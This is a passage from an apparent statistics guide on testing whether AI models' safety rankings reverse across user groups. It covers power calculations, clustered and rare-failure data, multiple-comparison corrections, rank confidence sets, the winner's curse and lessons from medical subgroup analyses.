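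Much of that advantage comes with more false positives. Bayman and colleagues also simulated a treatment that was moderately beneficial in two centres and had no effect in the other five, so there was no reversal. In the nearly balanced design, 61% of these trials produced a Bayes factor below 1/32, which counts as "very strong" evidence on the usual scale. The rate was 27% with the stricter threshold of 1/150, and the Gail–Simon test gave a false positive in 2% of trials. A safety evaluation could easily resemble this case, with one model clearly safer for a couple of user groups and nearly tied with the other for the rest.

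To correct this, the authors simulated many sets of true effects from their prior assumptions and chose thresholds that gave an average false-positive rate of 5% across the sets without a reversal. With three equal centres, the Bayes factor then had 74% power, the range test 73% and the Gail–Simon test 62%. With unequal centres, the figures were 73%, 70% and 60%.

The new threshold for the Gail–Simon statistic was 0.00000019, so the test would declare a reversal nearly every time the observed differences had mixed signs. The average error rate stays at 5% only because the prior made large effects common, and large effects seldom change sign by chance. If two AI models were equally safe in all three user groups, mixed signs would appear 75% of the time. Testers comparing nearly tied models would need a prior that allows for near ties to use such a threshold.

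### Are the standard tests too conservative?

A conservative test gives fewer false positives than its nominal level allows, and usually misses more real effects as a result. Boos and colleagues simulated six patterns of effects that varied in size but never changed sign. The Gail–Simon test falsely detected a reversal in 0% to 3% of runs. The range test did so in 2% to 4% of runs for five of the patterns and never for the sixth. In one of the patterns they simulated with a true reversal, the trial detected the average effect in 94% of runs and an ordinary interaction in 77%, but the Gail–Simon test detected the reversal in only 4% and the range test in 8%.

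A better test could recover only part of this loss. Boos and colleagues imagine a trial in ten equal centres, with 80% power to detect the average effect. The treatment works in eight centres and does harm in two, where the effect is as large as the average but in the opposite direction. An analyst who knew in advance which two centres to suspect, and tested only those, would have 35% power. No test that keeps its false-positive rate at 5% throughout H₀ can do better. If the treatment did harm in only one centre, the limit would be 22%. The remaining problem is too little data in the groups where the effect reverses, and the amount needed is calculated in the next section.

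With more than two groups, part of the loss does come from the tests. The Gail–Simon critical values are calculated for a worst case in which all but one of the groups have a true difference of zero. If most groups clearly favour model A, only a few could produce a positive difference by chance, and the test allows for far too many. Zhao and colleagues proposed conditioning as a remedy. To test whether all differences are at most zero, the tester calculates a one-sided p-value for each group, discards those above a threshold such as 0.5, divides the rest by the threshold, and combines the results using any standard method. The tester then repeats the procedure in the other direction and reports the larger of the two combined p-values.

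The division corrects for the bias that discarding results would usually cause, as long as the groups are independent and the p-values stay valid after the selection, as they do for one-sided tests of normal data. In a simulation with 20 groups at +1 standard error and 80 at −1, the Gail–Simon test had 3% power, and a conditional version of Fisher's method, which combines the logarithms of p-values, had about 50%.

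Heller and Solari applied a conditional test to the breast cancer data, which lowered the p-value from 0.088 to 0.040. They also developed a follow-up procedure to identify the groups responsible. At the 5% level, it confirmed opposite effects in younger women with low receptor levels and older women with high levels, but was inconclusive for the other two groups. The result is fragile because the procedure identifies no groups at the 3% level.

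With only two groups, conditioning raises the p-value. In the worked example, it leaves one p-value in each direction and doubles it, so the result is 0.035 instead of 0.018. There is little room to improve on the Gail–Simon test here. When one group's difference is beyond doubt, the test is an ordinary one-sided 5% test in the other group. It is very conservative only when both differences are close to zero. Zelterman (1990), in *On tests for qualitative interactions*, studied the most power that an unbiased test can have near zero and constructed a two-group test that attains it. But a reversal matters least to users when the models are nearly tied in both groups.

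Boos and colleagues instead measure the size of the interaction. Their interaction magnitude is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups divided by the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a normal distribution, a magnitude of 0.5 means that about 2% of groups have an effect in the opposite direction, and a magnitude of 1 means 16%. They suggest declaring an important interaction when a 95% lower confidence limit is above 0.5. In their simulations of true reversals, this rule detected an interaction in 37% to 98% of runs, compared with 3% to 75% for the Gail–Simon test. The comparison is not quite fair because the rule, by design, also detects large quantitative interactions, so it cannot show that a ranking reverses.

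The measure is also unstable when the average effect is near zero, as it was in the breast cancer trial. Boos and colleagues report magnitudes of 0.41 for the differences in survival and 1.93 for the log hazard ratios, and conclude that the interaction is not serious on the first scale. Their formula gives about 3.3 and 3.9. They seem to have left out a square root, and with the correct figures the interaction looks large on both scales.

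In an adaptive trial, researchers may alter the design partway through. *Testing for qualitative interactions between stages in an adaptive study* (Parker, 2009) found the Gail–Simon and range tests very conservative for checking whether a treatment's effect changes between the stages of such a trial. It proposed two criteria instead, both of which must be met. The effect in at least one stage must fall below the overall mean by at least the smallest effect that the study could identify as significant. The variation between stages must also exceed a critical value for significance, which researchers obtain by simulating their own design.

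Parker also questioned whether zero is the right dividing line. A drug with side effects has to beat the alternative by more than a small margin, so the decision to treat some patients can reverse even if the drug still benefits them, but less. If model A refuses many more legitimate requests than model B, an operator might want A only for user groups where it lowers the unsafe rate by at least 2 points. The operator can test whether that decision reverses across groups by adding 2 points to every d_g and then running the Gail–Simon test as before.

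## How many observations does each user group need?

The worked example of the Gail–Simon test assumed that the testers observed the two models' true unsafe rates exactly. Real samples vary, so the same two models can show a clear reversal in one evaluation and none in the next. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a reversal that exists. Testers can calculate it before collecting data if they guess the unsafe rates.

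### The power of the two-group test

With two user groups, the test detects a reversal when one group's z-score is below −1.645 and the other's is above 1.645. Let m_g be the size of the true model difference in group g, ignoring its sign, divided by its standard error. The observed z-score varies around m_g with a standard deviation of 1, so it passes the cut-off with probability Φ(m_g − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the groups' data are independent, the two probabilities multiply:

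power ≈ Φ(m_1 − 1.645) × Φ(m_2 − 1.645)

In the running example, model A is unsafe in 4% of adult conversations and 12% of teenage ones, and model B is unsafe in 6% of both. With 1,800 adult conversations per model, m is 2.76 and the adult group has an 87% probability of passing its test. With 200 teenage conversations per model, m is 2.11 and the probability is 68%. The power is the product of the two probabilities, about 59%. Adding only adult conversations cannot raise it above 68%.

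One way to reach 80% power is to give each group a probability of 89.4%, the square root of 80%. Each m must then be 1.645 + 1.25, or about 2.9. Solving for the number of conversations per model gives

n_g = 8.4 × [p_A,g(1 − p_A,g) + p_B,g(1 − p_B,g)] / d_g²

which comes to roughly 2,000 for adults and 380 for teenagers. The teenagers need fewer because their model difference is three times as large, and the required sample depends on the square of the difference. The table shows what happens to the teenage sample if model A's disadvantage is smaller.

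| A's unsafe rate for teenagers (B's is 6%) | Teenage conversations needed per model | Chance that 200 would be enough to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 380 | 68% |
| 10% | 770 | 43% |
| 8% | 2,700 | 19% |
| 7% | 10,200 | 11% |

Small samples also make detected reversals look larger than they are. If A's true rate is 8%, the standard error with 200 conversations is about 2.5 points, so only an observed difference of more than 4.2 points passes the test. Every difference that passes is therefore at least twice the true difference of 2 points.

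If teenagers are 10% of users and the testers sample users at random, they need about 3,100 conversations per model for 80% power. Recruiting extra teenagers can reduce this to 2,380. An uneven split between groups can reduce power. In seven-centre simulations by Bayman and colleagues with an effect of 24 percentage points in each centre, the Gail–Simon test had 21% power when the centres were nearly equal in size, but only 1% when most of the patients were in the one centre where the treatment did harm.

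### The medical rule of four

Trial statisticians often say that detecting an interaction takes four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Brookes and colleagues confirmed this figure by simulation in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (2001), and found that the multiplier rises to 100 or more when the interaction is less than a fifth of the overall effect. The fourfold rule also means that a trial with 80% power to detect the overall effect has only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size (Brookes and colleagues, *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, 2004).

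The factor of four comes from comparing two standard errors. Suppose two user groups are the same size and the estimated difference between the models has standard error s in each. The overall difference is the average of the two group differences, so its standard error is s/√2. The interaction is one group difference minus the other, so its standard error is s√2, twice as large. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the overall difference takes four times as many observations.

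The derivation assumes two equal groups with equal variances, and a single planned comparison. If the smaller group has a share w of the users, the multiplier becomes 1/[w(1 − w)], which is 11 for a group that makes up 10%. The derivation also applies to the ordinary interaction test, not the test for a reversal. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* gives an example of an interaction without a reversal, in which a cancer trial needs 120 patients per arm to detect an overall effect and 449 to detect that the treatment works only in patients with high-grade tumours. There is no reversal because the treatment harms neither group.

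An interaction equal to the overall effect can't be a reversal when the two groups are the same size. If both are 4 points, the model differences in the two groups are 2 and 6 points, which have the same sign. The signs differ only if the interaction is more than twice the overall effect. For interactions that large, Brookes and colleagues found that the interaction test had at least as much power as the test of the overall effect.

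The sample needed to detect a reversal depends on the difference between the models in each group, so the rule of four is a poor guide to it. In the running example, with a random sample of users and a two-sided test at the 5% level, testers need about 3,100 conversations per model to detect the reversal and about 5,500 to detect that A has the better aggregate score. The aggregate difference is harder to detect because the teenagers' result partly cancels the adults'. If A's rate for teenagers is 8%, testers instead need about 20,000 conversations per model to detect the reversal and about 3,000 to detect the aggregate difference.

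### Giving both models the same prompts

The calculations so far assume that each model has its own sample of conversations. If both models answer the same prompts, some of the noise cancels, because a prompt that is unusually likely to draw an unsafe reply from one model is often risky for the other too. With a correlation r between the models' graded replies, the term in square brackets in the sample-size formula falls by

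2r × √[p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B)]

At r = 0.5, the required sample falls from 380 to about 200 prompts for teenagers and from 2,000 to about 1,000 for adults. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calls this reduction in variance "free" and recommends paired comparisons whenever two models can answer the same questions.

But a correlation of 0.5 is high for rare failures. In the teenage group, it would mean A fails on about three quarters of the prompts where B fails. At a correlation of 0.2, the testers would still need about 300 teenage prompts. Pairing also works best for scripted prompts. In a free conversation, the user's second message depends on the model's first reply, so the two models share only the user's first message.

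If the user groups also share prompts, multiplying the two probabilities no longer gives the exact chance that both groups pass. When each group is well sampled, though, the true chance can't be much lower than the product. If each group has an 89.4% chance of passing, the chance that both pass is at least about 79%, whatever the correlation.

### What counts as an observation?

A safety evaluation can collect 2,000 model replies by using one prompt from each of 2,000 users, 100 prompts from each of 20 users, or 200 prompts with ten replies to each. These designs provide very different amounts of evidence because users differ from one another, prompts from the same user differ, and a model, which generates text partly at random, gives different replies to the same prompt.

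Miller's formula separates the last two sources. If n independent prompts each get K replies from both models, the variance of the observed model difference is

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of each model's score when it answers the same prompt repeatedly, and ω² is the variance between prompts in the true difference between the models. Adding prompts shrinks all three terms, while collecting more replies per prompt shrinks only the σ² terms.

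Miller works through an invented test with 198 questions, spread evenly from very hard to very easy, and two models whose underlying scores on them have a correlation of 0.5. With one answer per question, the smallest difference that the test can detect with 80% power is 12.9 points. Ten answers per question reduce it to 6.8 points, but no number of answers could reduce it below 5.7. (Miller prints 13.2 and 7.5 because he takes the correlation to cut the variance between questions by a third. By his own formula, it cuts it by half.)

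Whether that floor matters depends on what testers want to claim. *New Report* (2026), which introduces a statistical guide from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Testers who want to know only which model is safer on 200 particular prompts can find out by collecting enough replies to each prompt. To find out which is safer for teenagers, they also have to account for the uncertainty that comes from their choice of prompts.

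The best balance between prompts and repetitions also varies by task. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On the task using small tables of data, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the formal logic task, their performance varied less between questions, but their answers to each question were less consistent. Repetition would therefore help more on the logic task.

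*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends both a power analysis to choose the number of test items and several trials per item. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance mostly covers capability tests and leaves out red-teaming and tests of how models tend to behave, so anyone planning to compare unsafe rates has to adapt it. The UK's AI Security Institute has complained that analysts often overlook how evaluation data is nested, with repetitions inside questions and questions inside subject areas.

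Survey statisticians measure the cost of nesting with the design effect. If observations come in clusters of m, and two observations from the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose that half the variation in the grades of a model's replies comes from the prompt, so ρ = 0.5. Ten replies to each of 200 prompts then have a design effect of 5.5, so the 2,000 replies give about as much information as 360 independent ones. Even a hundred replies to each prompt would give less information than 400 independent replies.

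The same arithmetic applies to users. If 20 teenagers each hold ten conversations with a model, and ρ between conversations with the same teenager is 0.1, the 200 conversations are equivalent to about 105 independent ones. Adding more conversations with the same 20 teenagers cannot raise that number above 200, well short of the 380 in the running example. Similarly, testers who simulate teenagers with five written profiles have a sample of five profiles, however many prompts they attach to each.

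Evidence from real evaluations suggests that clustering can have a large effect or almost none. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each problem, generated from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95% confidence interval was about as wide as with 100 templates, but it contained the true score only 51% of the time. For this benchmark, ρ was about 0.74. On a programming benchmark where the clusters were software repositories, ρ was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

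A jailbreak test that puts many harmful requests into a few templates could have the same problem as the mathematics test, though its ρ might be quite different. Testers can estimate ρ from earlier results. Qiu used ten existing systems' scores on the programming benchmark to predict how much clustering would increase the standard deviation for other systems. The predictions were within 3% of the typical value when the tasks came from at least two repositories, but the errors were larger for individual systems. When two models answer the same prompts, the relevant ρ is the correlation between their prompt-by-prompt differences. It may be lower than the correlation between one model's scores, because the effect of a template cancels out if it is equally effective against both models.

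Translated prompts are a common source of observations that are not independent. Miller reports that on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error of the overall score is 1.88 times as large after allowing for the shared questions. The 2,500 items therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. A comparison within one language has only 250 questions, no matter how many other languages the test covers.

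### Rare failures and small groups

All the calculations above treat an observed rate as normally distributed, which is a bad approximation when there are few unsafe replies. If a model's true unsafe rate is 2% and testers collect 50 replies, there is a 36% chance that none is unsafe. The observed rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. Over all possible samples, this interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

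*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested intervals of this kind on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation in large samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The main simulations drew success rates evenly from 0% to 100%, and the normal approximation works better across that range than in a safety test where nearly every rate is close to zero.

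For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true rate under which the observed result would not be surprising, with the standard error calculated from each of those rates. With no unsafe replies in 50, it runs from 0% to 7.1%. For comparing two models, they recommend Bayesian intervals, including versions for paired and clustered questions. In their simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

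The choice between a z-test and Fisher's exact test can decide whether testers claim a reversal. For example, in one user group, model A gives 3 unsafe replies out of 50 and model B gives none. The z-score is 1.79 (one-sided p = 0.037), so this group passes its half of the reversal test. Fisher's exact test takes the three unsafe replies as given and calculates the chance that all of them would come from A if the models were equally safe. That chance is 12%, so the group fails under Fisher's test. With 50 replies per model and none of B's unsafe, A needs at least five unsafe replies for the group to pass it.

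The two-group reversal test consists of a one-sided test in each group, so testers can use an exact test in either or both groups without losing the 5% guarantee. If both models answer the same prompts, the exact test uses only the prompts on which one reply is safe and the other is not, and treats each as a fair coin toss. A p-value below 5% requires at least five such prompts, and with exactly five, the same model must give the safe reply every time.

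Bowyer and colleagues found Fisher's exact test too conservative in small samples. Their Bayesian method initially treats every unsafe rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each model. Applied to the 3-against-0 result, it gives a 94% probability that A is less safe than B. One can multiply such probabilities across two groups to estimate the probability of a reversal, but the starting assumption favors reversals. If all four rates are independent, the probability of a reversal is 50% before any data are collected, which few people would accept for two similar models.

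Better intervals describe the uncertainty more accurately but do not remove it. If the rates for teenagers in the running example were ten times lower, at 1.2% and 0.6%, A would still be unsafe twice as often as B, but the testers would need about 4,100 conversations with teenagers per model instead of 380.

### A probe with 25 to 50 prompts per language

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, September 2026) shows what very small groups can and can't establish. Gaikwad put 100 requests from the HarmBench safety benchmark to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in English and in machine translations into five other languages, and had a second model judge the replies. He designed the test to run on a laptop in about two hours so that people outside large laboratories could repeat it. He left out 25 requests about copyright because they measured ability more than safety. The model could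 recite song lyrics in English but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba. The table gives the unsafe rates for the remaining 75 requests, with 95% Wilson intervals.

| Language | Standard requests (50) | Contextual requests (25) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0% (0 to 7.1) | 0% (0 to 13.3) |
| Hindi | 4% (1.1 to 13.5) | 20% (8.9 to 39.1) |
| Swahili | 4% (1.1 to 13.5) | 24% (11.5 to 43.4) |
| Bengali | 8% (3.2 to 18.8) | 16% (6.4 to 34.7) |
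| Yoruba | 2% (0.4 to 10.5) | 24% (11.5 to 43.4) |
| Tagalog | 4% (1.1 to 13.5) | 12% (4.2 to 30.0) |

On the contextual requests, the upper limits for the five translated languages range from 30% to 43%. Gaikwad warns against relying on any single percentage and notes that Yoruba's 24% comes from six replies that no Yoruba speaker has checked. His main result pools the five languages, in which 35 of 375 replies were unsafe, compared with none of 75 in English (one-sided Fisher test, p = 0.0013).

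That test treats the 375 replies as independent, although they answer the same 75 requests in five translations. The result is still significant when the replies are grouped by request. If language made no difference, the English reply to each request would be as likely to be unsafe as any of the other five. For a request with one unsafe reply among the six, the chance that the English reply is safe would be 5/6, and with more unsafe replies it would be lower. Multiplying these chances over all the requests gives a p-value of at most (5/6)³⁵, or 0.0017, however the 35 unsafe replies are distributed among the requests.

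The probe covered only one model, so it could not have found a ranking reversal, and adding a second model would not have been enough. Suppose the second model's true unsafe rate on contextual requests in Yoruba were 12%, half of Llama's 24%. By the power formula, which is only rough at this size, a test with 25 requests would detect that difference about 30% of the time, or 46% if the two models' replies had a correlation of 0.5. Showing a reversal would also require a clear result in the opposite direction in another language. If the gap there were equally large, an 80% chance of detecting the reversal would take about 170 contextual requests in each language, or about 90 with the same correlation.

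## What happens when many models and groups are compared?

The sample sizes above are for testers who chose two models and two user groups in advance. Leaderboards compare far more. HUMAINE, a study of people's preferences discussed in a later section, compared 28 models across 22 demographic groups. Twenty-eight models form 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 pairs, and comparing each pair within every group gives 378 × 22 = 8,316 differences. The 22 groups form 231 pairs, so there are 378 × 231 = 87,318 combinations in which two models could trade places between two groups.

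### Reversals produced by chance

Suppose that two models are equally safe in every user group. In any one group, the observed difference is as likely to favour one model as the other, leaving aside exact ties. With G independent groups, the chance that every difference favours model A is (1/2)^G, and the chance that every difference favours model B is the same. The chance that the observed order differs somewhere is therefore

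1 − 2 × (1/2)^G = 1 − 2^(1−G)

If two models are equally safe, the chance that their measured order differs between at least two groups is 50% with two groups and 94% with five. With 22 groups, the models would keep the same order throughout in only about one in two million evaluations.

A true difference in safety between models makes chance reversals less likely, but only if the difference is large. The table shows the probability of at least one apparent reversal when model A is truly safer by the same amount in every group.

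| A's true lead in each group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 22 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1 standard error | 27% | 58% | 98% |
| 2 standard errors | 4% | 11% | 40% |
| 3 standard errors | 0.3% | 0.7% | 3% |

Adding models increases the number of reversals that appear by chance. If all 28 models are equally safe, an average of 189 of the 378 pairs will change order between any two groups. A table of group rankings will therefore show many reversals even when none are real.

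Significance tests remove most of these. An ordinary two-sided 5% test on each of the 8,316 differences would still produce about 416 false findings on average if all the models were equally safe. The two-group reversal test is stricter and gives an average of about two false reversals over 378 pairs if the models are tied in both groups. That average can reach 19 if the models are tied in one group and far apart in the other.

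### Two ways to control errors

The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false claim in a family of tests. Bonferroni's correction keeps it below 5% by testing each of m hypotheses at 5%/m, which for 378 pairs means a p-value below 0.00013. The correction is valid however the tests depend on one another, which matters for leaderboards because every model appears in 27 pairs. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never makes fewer claims than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/378, the next with 5%/377, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

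The false discovery rate is the expected share of false claims among all claims made. To keep it at or below 5%, Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 5%/m. The tester then makes the k claims with the smallest p-values. If ten pairs pass, the cut-off is ten times Bonferroni's. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have a particular kind of positive dependence, and comparisons that share a model may not meet either condition.

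Suppose that testers publish a list of 40 reversals. If they controlled the family-wise error rate at 5%, their procedure produces a list with one or more false entries at most one time in twenty. If they instead controlled the false discovery rate at the same level, about two of the 40 may be false, and nobody knows which. A developer who plans to retest every entry can accept that, but it gives less protection to a school that intends to act on a single entry.

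False discovery control also depends on the other comparisons in the family. If testers pool all 8,316 differences and 2,000 of them are obvious gaps between strong and weak models, the procedure allows about 100 false claims. Those will mostly be among the near ties, where false reversals arise.

The number of comparisons a correction must cover depends on how the testers chose the one they test. A school that picked two models and two user groups before seeing any data has made one comparison and needs no correction. Someone who scans the whole leaderboard and then tests its most striking reversal has to correct for every comparison they scanned.

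### What a correction costs

In the running example of adults and teenagers, a Bonferroni correction over 378 pairs raises the cut-off for each group's z-score from 1.645 to 3.65. For 80% power, the true difference in each group must then be 3.65 + 1.25 = 4.9 standard errors, up from 2.9. The required sample grows with the square of that number, so it nearly triples, from about 380 to 1,080 conversations per model for teenagers and from about 2,000 to 5,700 for adults. If the testers kept their original samples, their power would fall from 80% to about 5%.

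| What the testers search | Tests | Cut-off for z | Teenage conversations per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned pair, two planned groups | 1 | 1.645 | 380 |
| The current model against 27 others, two planned groups | 27 | 2.90 | 780 |
| All 378 pairs, two planned groups | 378 | 3.65 | 1,080 |
| All 378 pairs, all 22 groups | 16,632 | 4.53 | 1,500 |

The last row counts every difference twice, once for each direction. If all the claimed directions are correct, any reversal that combines two of them is also correct, so the testers do not have to correct for all 87,318 combinations.

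The cut-off rises slowly as tests accumulate, so the first few hundred comparisons raise it more than the next several thousand. Even so, 1,500 conversations with teenagers for each of 28 models comes to 42,000, and the other 21 groups would need conversations of their own. Hierarchical models, the subject of the next section, are an alternative to such corrections.

### P-values that are too large

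Bonferroni's correction treats every test as though the true difference were at the boundary of the null hypothesis, which is zero for a one-sided test. Such a test gives a p-value below 5% exactly 5% of the time only if the true difference is zero. Suppose the null hypothesis is "model A is at least as safe as B for this group" and A is safer by two standard errors. The median p-value is then 0.98, and a value below 5% occurs about once in 7,500 evaluations. Zhao and colleagues call such p-values conservative.

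The two-group reversal test is also conservative when two models are tied in both groups. Such a pair passes the corrected cut-off of 0.00013 about once in 29 million tests, compared with once in 7,600 in the worst case that the correction allows for. The real family-wise error rate on a leaderboard full of near ties can therefore be far below 5%, which makes the correction stricter than necessary.

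An example from Zhao and colleagues shows how serious this problem can be within a single comparison. Of 100 one-sided p-values, two are 0.001 and the other 98 are close to 1. Bonferroni's correction multiplies the smallest by 100 and gives 0.1, while Fisher's method gives 1. An analyst can see that the 98 large values show no sign of an effect, but deleting them would be cheating, because the data determined which ones to delete.

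Conditioning, the remedy described earlier, adjusts for the deletion by dividing each remaining p-value by the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the two remaining p-values each double to 0.002. Bonferroni's correction then multiplies by 2 instead of 100, which gives 0.004. Fisher's method, applied to the same two p-values, gives 0.00005.

Conditioning noticeably reduces power when few of the p-values are conservative. In a simulation with 20 weak effects of one standard error and 80 effects of exactly zero, it cut the power of Fisher's method from 74% to 57%. Zhao and colleagues brought the power back up to 71% by using the data to choose the threshold. The analyst lowers the threshold in steps, using only the p-values already discarded to decide whether to continue, so the final test on the remaining ones is still valid.

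They applied the method to 55 schools that had replaced the long summer holiday with shorter, more frequent breaks. On average, pupils' achievement improved. Fisher's method gave no evidence that the change had done harm anywhere (p = 0.22), but the conditional version gave p = 0.0002. No single school stood out at the 1% level, and the conditional result combines weak evidence from several schools. When they grouped the schools into 11 districts, the evidence for a reversal disappeared (p = 0.11).

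The method requires independent groups, but the same person may belong to both an age group and a language group. Zhao and colleagues prove that the conditional Bonferroni test remains approximately valid when there are many tests and every pair is equally correlated, but overlapping user groups would rarely meet the second condition.

### Confidence sets for ranks

Many leaderboard readers want to know a model's rank rather than 378 test results. A confidence set for a model's rank lists the ranks consistent with the data. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives a simple rule for constructing one.

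The tester first computes confidence intervals for all the pairwise differences, wide enough that in 95% of evaluations every interval contains the true difference. For each model, the tester then uses the intervals to count the rivals that are clearly safer and those that are clearly less safe. If 3 of 28 models are clearly safer than model A and 15 are clearly less safe, A's rank is between 4 and 13. Whenever every interval contains the true difference, every model's range of ranks contains its true rank.

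A buyer interested in a single model needs only the 27 differences that involve it. These give a marginal confidence set for that model's rank, which is usually narrower than a simultaneous set, which must cover every model's rank at once. *csranks* (2024) describes an R package for both kinds and also covers confidence sets for the models that could be among the best few.

Separate confidence intervals for each model's score are a poor way to compare models, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is clear, particularly if both answered the same prompts. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* therefore builds its rank sets from the differences between models' scores. In one example, drawn from a dataset of about 55,000 human comparisons, the estimated order of five models changed as prompts became longer.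 The rank sets also widened, and beyond a certain length the data no longer supported any order among several of the models, so some of the apparent reversals were unresolved.

A tester can use rank sets to show that a reversal exists without identifying which pair of models reversed. If model A's rank is between 3 and 6 for adults and between 10 and 14 for teenagers, then at most five models are safer than A for adults and at least nine are for teenagers. Barring exact ties, at least four models must therefore be less safe than A for adults but safer for teenagers. For 95% confidence in that conclusion, the tester can use 97.5% rank sets in each group. Two models can still show a clear reversal when their rank sets in the two groups overlap, because the sets also reflect uncertainty about all the other models.

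### The winner's curse

Ranking also tends to make the top model look safer than it is. Suppose that 28 models all have a true unsafe rate of 6%, and testers collect 200 conversations with each. The lowest observed rate will typically be about 3%, half that model's true rate. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

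Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random sample of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on that sample, and recorded how much higher the top model scored on the sample than on the full benchmark. They then scaled the average excess to the benchmark's full size. Each sample was smaller than the benchmark (for example, about 270 of 500 tasks). With full-size samples, small chance differences between equally good models would still affect the new rankings, and the method could misjudge the bias.

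The estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, a snapshot from February 2026 covered 173 models. The two joint leaders scored 79.2%, which the correction lowered to 78.3%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, while the third-placed model came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the leading tier, a group whose plausible ranks had at least one position in common. During 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated overstatement of 0.9 points.

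The correction was checked by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring the winner on the other half. It reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73, and from 1.41 to 0.21 in simulations with known true scores.

Their LiveBench results are the most relevant to user groups. They analysed the benchmark both as a whole and in three parts, and the same 81 models appear in every row.

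| Part of LiveBench | Tasks | Top score | Corrected | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 318 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 |
| Language | 140 | 69.8% | 67.9% | 4 |
| Coding | 128 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 2 |
| Instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

One model led clearly on the combined tasks, but 19 models could not be distinguished on the 50 instruction-following tasks. Among closely matched models, the overstatement of the winner's performance shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. A leaderboard that lists a winner for each user group will therefore tend to overstate the winner's performance most in the smallest groups.

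These benchmarks measure ability rather than safety. The correction accounts only for chance differences in which tasks a benchmark contains, not for variation between repeated responses or between judges. Xu and colleagues also warn that it can overcorrect when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

### Star signs and heart attacks

Medicine has decades of experience with subgroup claims, and its best-known warning about them is a joke from the ISIS-2 trial. The trial randomly assigned about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks to aspirin or a placebo for a month. Vascular causes killed 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin and 1,016 of the 8,600 on the placebo, a 23% reduction in the odds of vascular death. Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis* reports that the editors of the *Lancet* wanted a table of subgroup results, and that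 the investigators agreed on condition that its first line compared patients by astrological sign.

| Star sign | Deaths on aspirin | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% for Geminis and Libras and to lower them by 28% for everyone else. An ordinary interaction test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.002. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) explains that the investigators had looked at all twelve signs and grouped the least promising ones. A Bonferroni correction for the 66 possible pairs of signs raises the p-value to about 0.13. Even without a correction, the two-group reversal test would not have found a significant reversal, because the one-sided p-value for harm to Geminis and Libras is about 0.25.

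Even if aspirin helped patients of every star sign equally, and the signs were equally common, the chance that patients of at least one sign would appear harmed was more than half. Results also varied by star sign in an earlier trial, ISIS-1, which tested the heart drug atenolol. According to a table from Oxford's clinical trials unit, CTSU, the drug cut deaths during the first day or so by 71% among Leos, compared with 30% overall. When the investigators counted deaths over the first week instead, the benefit was significant only among Scorpios.

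Results like these strengthened skepticism about qualitative interactions. In *Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients* (1991), Yusuf and colleagues advised that apparent qualitative interactions "should generally be disbelieved" because they had usually not replicated consistently. They considered quantitative interactions much more likely, and probably present whether or not a trial detects them.

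Later evidence supports their caution. In a sample of 64 randomised trials, the abstracts made 117 claims about subgroup differences, but a significant interaction test supported only 46 of them. The investigators had planned 13 of the 46 analyses in advance and corrected one for multiple testing. By 2016, other researchers had tried to corroborate just five of the 46 claims, and all five attempts failed. But that is a small sample, and even if every attempt was reliable, five failures are compatible with up to 45% of such claims being true.

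### Do AI models resemble drugs?

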